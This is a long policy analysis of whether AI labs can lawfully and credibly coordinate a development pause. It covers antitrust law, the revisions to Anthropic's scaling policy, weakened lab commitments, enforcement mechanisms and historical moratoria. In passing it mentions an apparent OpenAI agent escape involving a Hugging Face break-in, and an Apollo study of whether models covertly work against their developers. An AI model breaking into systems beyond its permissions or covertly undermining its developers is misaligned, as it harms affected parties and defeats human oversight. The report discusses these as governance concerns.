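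The plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. They claim that the companies' deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer. As confirmation, they cite a 15 September statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They don't claim that the labs' safety concerns are fake, and they don't need to if the per se rule applies.

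The endorsements are weak evidence of a deal between the companies. Their vagueness makes them nearly worthless as promises but helps the companies in court. Altman agreed with an essay, which isn't the same as agreeing to train smaller models. Lehane's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs, but labs can work together on testing for weeks without limiting anyone's output.

The lawsuit may still discourage cooperation. Stan reports that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a lab shouldn't even ask in public whether a pause is legal.

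### Ways to make a joint pause legal

Regulators could offer guidance, or Congress could either permit a joint pause or require one.

| Route | Would it protect a joint pause? | Main weakness | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New federal guidelines | Partly, by explaining which pauses regulators would weigh and not condemn outright | Customers and states could still sue | Revision under way in July |
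| Business review letter | Partly, by giving the Justice Department's view of one specific plan | Customers and states could still sue | Available now |
| Existing law on joint research | No, it excludes agreements to limit output | Congress would have to amend it | In force |
| Exemption for AI security | Perhaps, for limited delays | Might not cover a long or general pause | Bill introduced in July |
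| Legal duty to stop | Yes | Binds only companies under that law | Sanders bill introduced in September |

Guidance is the quickest of the new measures because it doesn't require Congress to act. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 without replacing them. They opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines in 2026, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked in its submission for guidance on AI safety. The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

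Labs could meanwhile request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department gives its view of a proposed agreement. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, recommended this for a group of companies cooperating on AI security. A senior American official seemed open to persuasion in September, saying enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. But a favorable letter from the Justice Department wouldn't have stopped the four consumers from suing.

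Congress already gives some protection to companies that do research together. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge qualifying ventures by the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. Felstead proposes extending this protection to limits on output that demonstrably reduce a specific AI risk, expire after a set period, and are reviewed through a transparent process.

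In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to exempt some cooperation on AI security from competition law. Companies that notified the Justice Department in writing could share information and coordinate "limited delays or restrictions", according to PolicyRisk's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. Courts could halt any cooperation that harmed competition or made the security risk worse.

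The bill's sponsors were thinking largely of Chinese companies copying American models. But a supporter quoted by Senator Banks's office (2026) also mentioned "a serious loss of control", so the bill might cover a joint delay after an escape like OpenAI's. A two-year halt because AGI is too dangerous in general would be hard to describe as limited. The protection is also an affirmative defence, so a lab would have to prove it after being sued. Schnabel and Crane (2026) argue in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that the bill would still help, because legal uncertainty deters legitimate cooperation.

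### Could an exemption shelter a cartel?

A joint pause could be profitable even if AI posed no danger. Suppose three labs each spend $10 billion a year on new models, mainly to avoid losing customers to each other. If all three stop, each keeps its customers and saves $10 billion a year. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether they had stopped because they feared AI or because they wanted to save money.

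Companies have used safety as an excuse to limit competition before. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with their supporters to keep competing plastic conduit out of the association's electrical code. The Supreme Court later refused to shield them from antitrust liability.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had a related worry about AI companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. New rules could keep smaller competitors out, and an exemption would let the established companies coordinate behind that barrier. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him, speaking for himself, as saying "All of my alarm bells go off." Ferguson isn't against guidance, though, and had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines.

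By October the Trump administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance. One thought that even guidance should not let regulators trade competition against safety, since they might then have to consider every other social goal too.

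A narrow exemption could reduce the danger of collusion. Congress could require an outside body to confirm the trigger, set an end date and forbid the labs to discuss prices. Those terms would make it harder to use the exemption to form a cartel, and companies that feared their own models should be able to accept them.

A law requiring labs to stop would avoid most of the antitrust problem. Felstead notes that companies obeying a legal duty aren't conspiring, and the government would decide when the pause began and ended. American courts generally protect joint lobbying, so the labs might be free to campaign together for such a law in Congress, even if they couldn't lawfully arrange a pause among themselves.

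### European Union law

An American exemption wouldn't protect the labs in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans anticompetitive agreements and looser coordination between companies, including those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, even though the companies hadn't fixed any prices.

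Companies can defend an agreement under EU law if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefits, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. Labs would have to argue that slowing AI down counts as progress, perhaps because customers would get safer models. The EU's rules on joint research don't fit a pause well either, because they list "a quicker launch" of products among the expected benefits. According to Law360, Europe's top antitrust enforcer said in September that competition between AI companies reduces risk, which suggests the Commission would be hard to persuade.

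## Have labs kept their promises to pause, and what could bind them?

Labs have usually rewritten their promises to pause before the conditions for pausing were met, rather than meeting those conditions and carrying on. Anthropic is the best-documented case because it published each version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and its staff have argued publicly about the changes.

### Three versions of Anthropic's promise

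Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required stricter ones as models became more dangerous. A model that could help people make biological weapons, for example, would need ASL-3 protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models outpaced its safeguards, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

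The first version of Anthropic's promise to pause had an exception in a footnote, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. That exception was so narrow that it would probably never have applied.

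Version 2, published in October 2024, greatly widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and was putting the world at serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it used the exception, it would admit how much risk AI posed, including the risk from its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

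Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, dated 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund note that under version 2, Anthropic started from strong safeguards for future models and could weaken them if rivals were careless. Under version 3.0, it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead, on the terms set out in Appendix A.

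Suppose Anthropic reaches a threshold without the safeguards it wanted, and its nearest rival is a few months behind and has revealed nothing about its precautions. Under version 2, Anthropic would have had to pause, at least until the rival was about to cross the threshold too. Under version 3, it can continue, provided it doesn't regard a few months as a significant lead.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including the ASL-3 protections it activated in May 2025, but gave up promises about later models. It no longer commits to security strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its models, and only recommends this to the industry as a whole. It also dropped a promise to make a full safety case once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Instead, it publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it describes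 as non-binding.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He was arguing that a pause by one lab backfires because its rivals carry on. He also denied that the company was making a U-turn.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, objected to binding promises more generally. He argued that a lab setting its own red lines years in advance has little information, so it may choose badly and regret it, as he thinks Anthropic sometimes did. Mowshowitz replied that anyone who doesn't want to make a binding promise could say the same.

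Red lines can also distort the tests. Under the old policy, Anthropic faced very costly safeguards or even a pause if it declared that a model had crossed a threshold, so it had a reason not to. Test results are often unclear, as METR found with Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and a company will be tempted to choose an interpretation that saves it billions of dollars.

However, a company without red lines may never have to decide whether to pause. Chris Painter of METR worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. A threshold gives outsiders something specific to ask about, even if the company is tempted to fudge the answer.

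Karnofsky also gave a political reason, writing that the situation might be different if there were strong and broad political will to treat AI like nuclear power and slow it down as much as safety required. One commenter replied that labs help create that will, and that Anthropic should tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Amodei partly did this in September, when he called for a slower pace.

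### Did Anthropic break its word?

Anthropic did not break the literal terms of its commitment to pause, because it had always reserved the right to revise the policy and did so before the policy had forced it to pause.

But people outside the company had good reason to think the promise was firmer than that. Evan Hubinger once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the critic plainly hadn't read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger also predicted a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would force it to pause at some point. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether that would happen, and the probability has fallen to about 0%.

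Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, complained that Anthropic and its staff had used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to regulate. If he is right, Anthropic benefited as if the promise were firm, although it did not have to keep it.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted part of this. He wrote that the company and many of its staff, himself included, had shown poor judgement by making the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be. But he thought Hubinger's comment was a bad example, and said no version of the policy had made clear what a "commitment" was. He also disclosed that early discussion of something like version 3 was widely accessible to staff by January 2025. Staff could therefore see the change coming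 about thirteen months before the public learned of it, while outsiders were still relying on the old policy.

Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for admitting that it wouldn't keep the promise, and for doing so before it had to choose. He still counts this as a broken promise that people had relied on, and treats whatever Anthropic now calls a commitment as a statement of intent. It reminds him of an earlier episode, when many people understood from Anthropic's staff that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and it then did. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account.

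Habryka's position seems fair. A company can have a good reason to break a promise, but its rivals will still trust its next promise less, and a joint pause depends on that trust.

### Is candour better than an empty promise?

Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options. It could have paused as promised and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the last option because they would rather see a company be honest about its constraints than leave in place a commitment it wasn't going to follow.

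They were mostly negative at first. Their view improved partly because they value the new risk reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why it decided to proceed. They had also never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they felt less had been lost than other critics did.

Still, Williams and Freund think the change weakened the outside pressure on Anthropic. A company that had promised to pause and then released a model without adequate safeguards would have faced a public outcry and possibly action by regulators. Anthropic can now publish a report that calls the risk unacceptable, release the model anyway and justify the decision, and they don't expect the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more transparent.

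The case for candour is persuasive if those were the only options, but Anthropic could also have made a smaller promise, such as to stop for 30 days, publish its evidence and ask its rivals to match the pause. OpenAI paused twice later in 2026, each time for less than 30 days, without obvious harm to its business. Williams and Freund suggest other promises that Anthropic could have kept, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases a very capable model.

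### Other labs changed their promises too

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu, signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said the companies had committed not to develop or deploy models "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated", according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*.

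That amounts to a promise to pause, with no exception for careless rivals. But each company sets its own danger thresholds and can move them, so version 3 of Anthropic's policy doesn't clearly violate the Seoul commitments, although it is hard to reconcile with Donelan's description of them.

About a year before Anthropic dropped its pause, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added exceptions based on what rivals do. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, ruled out further development of a model that still posed a critical risk after safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections, provided it acknowledged the change publicly and judged that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

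Google DeepMind wrote in May 2024 that it would pause development or deployment, or take other precautions, if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it added that it might follow its own framework only if other organisations adopted similar measures. Anthropic's change came later, in 2026, so it can't have caused either statement, though it may have made it easier for other labs to follow.

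The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the broadest attempt to grade the labs. In July 2026 its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, and called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They worked mainly from public documents, and five companies also answered a survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The industry's weakest category was plans for keeping control of a very capable system, and it was each company's worst category or close to it.

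The institute has long campaigned for drastic action on AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its fears, so the grades may be harsh. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models for others to adapt. But the finding about pauses depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare a lab's old policy with its new one.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on eight promises made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards, using a detailed rubric and only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. For protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a stolen model, the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

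Some of those eleven may guard their weights well but say little about it. But none of the eight promises was to pause, and keeping that promise would require a lab to give up far more.

### What the labs did after September

The heads of four labs endorsed a slower pace on 12 September 2026. OpenAI took the most visible steps afterwards. It stopped its frontier training for part of that month. Rugaber and colleagues report that it also halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns. Altman said on television the next day that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model".

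Labs continued to launch new models. In November, Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber. These launches are compatible with pacing, since a lab can release finished models while it slows work on the next ones.

The available measurements don't show a slowdown. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's tests of public models that the abilities most useful for AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. OpenAI published data in November on how well its base models predict unseen text. METR calculated from these data that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

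Both results mostly reflect work that the labs did before September, so a recent slowdown might not show up in them yet. Outsiders would also struggle to recognise a slowdown, because no lab has published how fast it had planned to go. A lab that went 10% slower than its unpublished plan would look much like one that hadn't slowed down.

The labs have done more to involve outside evaluators. After Anthropic gave a METR team access much like an employee's, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise to match Anthropic.

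Apollo, for example, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. The team can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask the team to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and the team may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning to date.

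These investigations are serious, and OpenAI allowed them voluntarily. But each has a set subject, and Apollo's has an end date, so none of the groups could be relied on to notice a secret training run elsewhere in the company. An evaluator verifying a pause would need wider access for as long as the pause lasted.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the prospectus that Anthropic made public in October as it prepared to sell shares. He concludes that Anthropic will host evaluators even if other labs don't, but will pace its development only if the whole industry does, which matches Amodei's essay. Mowshowitz also says that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if this fails. That plan is harder to reconcile with the essay, in which Amodei had written a month earlier that this process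 must be pursued "very carefully, if at all".

### What it would take to bind a lab

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it or going back on it. A promise binds a company only if the company would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it, after allowing for the chance that nobody enforces it.

To deter a lab from breaking a promise to pause, a penalty would have to exceed what the lab would forgo by pausing. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. If a pause kept revenue flat for a quarter in which it would otherwise have grown by 45% again, Anthropic would forgo about $7.6 billion. The penalty would have to exceed that amount, or $15 billion if there was only a 50% chance of enforcement.

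So far the main penalty has been anger. Mowshowitz points out that people were supposed to enforce the old policy through public anger, and Karnofsky took the complaints as a further reason to avoid hard commitments. Anger didn't preserve the pause commitment, though it probably has some effect on a company that recruits people who care about safety.

### Boards and trusts

A board can stop a lab without going to court, as long as the staff obey. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A board that ordered a long pause might face a similar revolt, especially if employees' shares were losing value.

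Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust partly to protect its mission from commercial pressure. But Mowshowitz reports that the founders hold a special class of shares and, together with employees, can overrule the Trust. The Trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* adds that the company warns shareholders they may find it hard to replace directors and managers.

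This arrangement gives Anthropic's founders unusual freedom to decide whether to pause. Outside investors couldn't easily remove them for pausing, and neither the investors nor the Trust could easily make them pause.

A lab could reduce that freedom by writing a pause commitment into its corporate charter. In Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, directors generally can't change a charter without a shareholder vote, which would at least happen in the open. But if a company's founders and employees control enough votes, the same people who want to drop the commitment could approve the change.

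### Contracts

A lab could also sign a contract with a non-competitor, such as a university or a charity, which would raise fewer antitrust problems than a contract between labs. For example, a lab might deposit $10 billion with a bank and agree to forfeit it to a fund for safety research if a named panel finds that a trigger has occurred and the lab keeps training for more than 30 days.

The lab has to set the money aside in advance because American courts often refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is much larger than the other side's loss. A deposit might still end up in court, but the lab would have to sue to get its money back, and in the meantime everyone would know that it had broken its promise.

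The labs' existing contracts discourage a pause. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power and has $131 billion on hand. The company expects to cover much of the difference from future sales, and it would still owe many of the payments if it stopped training better models. A lab that wanted to be able to pause could ask its suppliers for the right to postpone deliveries during a pause or to resell the capacity, but it would probably have to pay for that right.

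### State laws

Two state laws require labs to publish their safety frameworks. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, report serious safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act is similar and is due to take effect in January 2027.

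SB 53 turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. If a lab promised in its framework to pause at a certain threshold but carried on past it, California's attorney general could sue it.

The first of three weaknesses is the size of the fine, at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in about that much every eight minutes in the third quarter. New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations, which makes little difference at this scale.

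A lab can also change its framework. California requires it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change, so the public may hear about a weaker promise only after the lab has adopted it. A law requiring six months' notice before a lab weakens a promise would give rivals, customers and legislators time to react, while still letting labs correct mistakes.

Finally, a lab can keep its most ambitious promises out of the document that the law covers. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. A promise that appears only in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy may not bind the company in the same way, though the ban on false statements might still apply.

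Ordinary lawsuits could cost a lab more than these fines. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, under a California law against computer intrusion. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the plaintiffs say OpenAI can't use its agents' autonomy as a defense. If courts agree, labs will have a stronger reason to stop when their agents misbehave, whether or not they have promised to. But courts award damages only after the harm is done, and no court could collect them after the catastrophes that worry people most.

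### What a lab tells investors and customers

Under American securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration documents, usually without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A prospectus is therefore a good place to find out which claims a lab is willing to be legally responsible for.

Anthropic's S-1 filing contains more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, according to Law360. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company doesn't promise to slow down alone.

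Under securities law, a company faces less legal risk if it warns of every danger and promises very little. The law is therefore more useful for exposing empty promises than for getting companies to make firm ones.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, which could include a lab that advertised a safety promise it wasn't keeping. The FTC would first have to show that the promise mattered to customers. Duball points out that when President Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors in AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

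### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of the main American labs and Nvidia signed an accord, the labs' newest joint promise. The companies agreed to put "robust internal controls" on their models, hire an independent external auditor to assess the controls, and set up a board committee to review the auditor's findings.

Nobody announced a way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. Earlier the same day, he had promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps in it or had previously promised them.

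The accord may still have some effect. OpenAI presented its November agreements with evaluators as a way of meeting it. The board committees could matter too, because directors who have read an auditor's warning can't later claim that nobody told them. That would be an improvement at OpenAI if, as a *New York Times* report cited by Duball says, the company ignored concerns that staff raised about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in.

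Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Congress seems unlikely to do so soon. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had made an earlier House report on AI out of date and that consensus was hard to reach.

### Do the labs mean it?

Critics including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accuse the labs of offering a pause that they never expect to make. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, says that as far as he can recall, AI companies that promise to do something safe and expensive later have reneged "as soon as the bill comes due". His one exception is Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind to sell it to Google with an ethics board. Yudkowsky says Google then broke its promises about the board.

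In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories object that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite its decision to drop the pause. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some of them want AI to advance faster, so they don't all object for the same reasons.

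Anthropic's staff have answered this sort of charge in different ways. Sam Bowman, a researcher, wrote in the debate over version 3 that the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be. He said the new commitments "still have some heft" because they let outsiders verify more. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had sought a middle way between refusing to build AI and building it recklessly. He added that it had kept campaigning for regulation even when people accused it of hype or of trying to capture the regulators.

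The labs have also made some sacrifices. OpenAI stopped training twice and put off its stock market listing. Even Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with standing up for its beliefs in a confrontation with the US Department of War. He takes this as a sign that a lab is more likely to take a stand today than to keep a promise to take one later.

A lab's leaders may also sincerely promise to pause and then fail to do it because a rival is two months behind, the test results are ambiguous and the company owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power. Anthropic's staff seem to have believed in the 2023 promise. Some were sad when the company dropped it, and Thomas described feeling something like grief.

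For that reason, outsiders can learn more from which commitments a lab has made hard to undo than from how strongly its leaders feel. A lab that expected to keep its promise would lose little by putting down a deposit or agreeing to give six months' notice before changing the terms. Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost to itself, and he has asked readers to remind him.

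## How did conditional pauses work out in other fields?

No AI lab is known to have stopped because a rival did, so the best evidence on conditional promises comes from outside AI. Governments and scientists have tried four well-documented versions since 1958. Three led to stops lasting between seven months and almost three years. The fourth, a European offer on climate, never took effect.

### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

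The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to the National Security Archive (2003). As fear of radioactive fallout grew, the Soviet Union declared on 31 March 1958 that it would stop testing if nobody else tested (Kimball and Boese, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, 2003), but the United States and Britain kept testing.

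That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether cheating could be detected. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. President Dwight Eisenhower made his offer the next day, 22 August, in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958). Once treaty talks began, the United States would hold no tests for a year "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". It would then renew the suspension each year if an inspection system was working and wider arms talks were making progress.

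The offer had a start date, a time limit and a condition for the main rival to meet. But nobody had built the control posts, so each side had to rely on its own instruments and spies.

The Soviet Union failed to meet the condition in the first week. Talks opened on 31 October and the United States stopped testing, but Soviet tests continued into November. Eisenhower said in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (7 November 1958) that this released the United States from its offer, but that it would continue its suspension for the time being. The Soviet Union had already finished its series on 3 November, and it didn't test again for almost three years. If the American suspension had ended automatically at the first breach, the moratorium would probably have collapsed within days.

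The treaty talks stalled over inspection. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, since an underground test can look like an earthquake. The Soviets thought the inspectors would be spies. On 29 December 1959, Eisenhower announced in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the suspension would expire two days later. The United States would then be free to resume testing, but would announce it in advance. Meanwhile, it would continue its weapons research in the laboratory.

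The American promise not to test lasted 14 months. For the next 20 months the United States promised only to give notice before testing, yet none of the three countries tested.

France exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and several more over the following year. It had never joined the testing moratorium, but it was an American ally, and the pause the Soviet Union declared in 1958 depended on nobody else testing. The Press' *Test Ban Talks* (1961) reports that in May 1961 the Soviet delegate in Geneva warned that further French tests might oblige his country to resume. Eisenhower's offer mentioned only Soviet tests, so the two sides had never agreed on what a test by a fourth country would mean for the moratorium.

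The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and did so on 1 September. The French tests were probably more of a pretext than a cause. In their *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), American intelligence agencies wrote that they thought the Soviet military wanted to test new weapons, most urgently for missile defence, and that the Berlin crisis had then persuaded Soviet leaders, probably in late July, to go ahead. Preparations at the test sites had been under way for many months.

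The United States was much less prepared because it had dismantled most of its testing facilities. It managed a small underground test within two weeks but didn't test in the atmosphere until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union. In a March 1962 address, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, President John F. Kennedy said that a country can't stay ready to test, because top scientists won't keep working on an experiment that may never happen and large laboratories can't stay on alert in case another country breaks an agreement. He said the United States now knew enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

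Kennedy accused the Soviet Union of breaking its moratorium on nuclear testing. The accusation was fair about the secrecy, but little of the moratorium remained, because the American commitment had expired 20 months before the Soviet Union resumed testing and France had already tested.

It is also unclear how many tests the moratorium prevented. At their 1953 to 1958 rate, the three countries would have held about 110 atmospheric tests during the 34 months it lasted. After it collapsed, the United States and the Soviet Union held more than 200 tests in 16 months, about four times the old rate. The comparison is rough because the later figure includes underground tests and the Cold War had become more tense. But both militaries had also spent almost three years collecting designs they wanted to test.

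### The treaty of 1963

In June 1963, Kennedy pledged that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as no other country did. Only 15 months earlier, he had ruled out another moratorium without inspectors. The new pledge covered only atmospheric tests, which governments can detect from far outside the country responsible, without inspectors.

That also removed the dispute over inspections, which had blocked a treaty for years. The Americans had reduced their demand from 20 inspections a year to perhaps five or six, but the Soviets had never offered more than three. On 2 July, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted the idea of a ban that left out underground tests. Negotiators agreed on the text in only ten days. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, and it took effect on 10 October.

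The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere after signing the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. France and China refused to sign and continued atmospheric tests, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty survived because the three original members could tolerate a few tests by weaker powers.

The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. Kimball and Boese point out that testing continued underground for three more decades, and that Kennedy had won his generals' support by promising an aggressive underground testing programme. With the fallout gone, the public also lost interest in a complete ban. Negotiators didn't finish one until 1996, and it has never come into force.

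### Europe's climate offer, 2007 to 2020

The European Union's promise on emissions followed the same logic as a lab's offer to do more if its rivals do. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency Conclusions* (2007) record that EU leaders adopted it at a summit on 8 and 9 March 2007. The EU would cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 20% below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever anyone else did. The cut would be 30% if other developed countries committed themselves to "comparable" reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed "adequately".

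The leaders didn't define either word numerically. In a 2010 presentation, Van Ierland interpreted the condition as requiring developed countries to cut emissions by 25% to 40% and developing countries to keep theirs 15% to 30% below the expected level.

The test came at the UN climate summit in Copenhagen in December 2009, where rich countries offered a combined cut of no more than 18%, according to *EU agrees to make lowest climate offer to UN*. In an informal paper, the European Commission, the EU's executive, mainly blamed the United States and Russia (Reuters' *Conditions for EU to deepen CO2 cuts not met*, 2010). In May 2010 the Commission formally stated that the conditions were "clearly not met", and the EU never decided otherwise.

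The EU therefore judged for itself whether its condition had been met. The Commission assessed the other countries' offers, and the member governments decided what to do. This required no inspectors because the condition depended on public pledges, but a government that thought its offer was comparable had no one to appeal to if the EU disagreed.

Meanwhile, the recession had made a 30% cut cheaper. In 2008 the Commission had expected the 20% cut to cost at least €70 billion in 2020. In *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* (2010), it lowered that estimate to €48 billion and put the cost of a 30% cut at €81 billion. The larger cut would therefore cost at most €11 billion more than the Commission had expected in 2008 for the smaller one. But the Commission also noted that businesses had less money to invest.

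Governments kept the condition on the offer, which Ed Miliband, Britain's energy secretary, called "a very important signal" (DW's *Climate priorities*, 2010). The EU still listed the offer in a presentation to the UN in December 2014. By 2012 the EU's emissions were already 19.2% below the 1990 level. Climate Action Network's *Over achievement or under ambition?* (2014) criticized the EU for being pleased with itself for beating an easy target while committing to nothing more.

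EU emissions were 26% below the 1990 level in 2019 and 34% below it in 2020, according to EurActiv's *EU overshoots 2020 climate target, records 34% drop in emissions* (2022). The EU therefore exceeded the 30% cut it had made conditional on action by other countries, even though they never met the condition. It might have fallen short without the pandemic, which helped to cut emissions by 11% in a single year.

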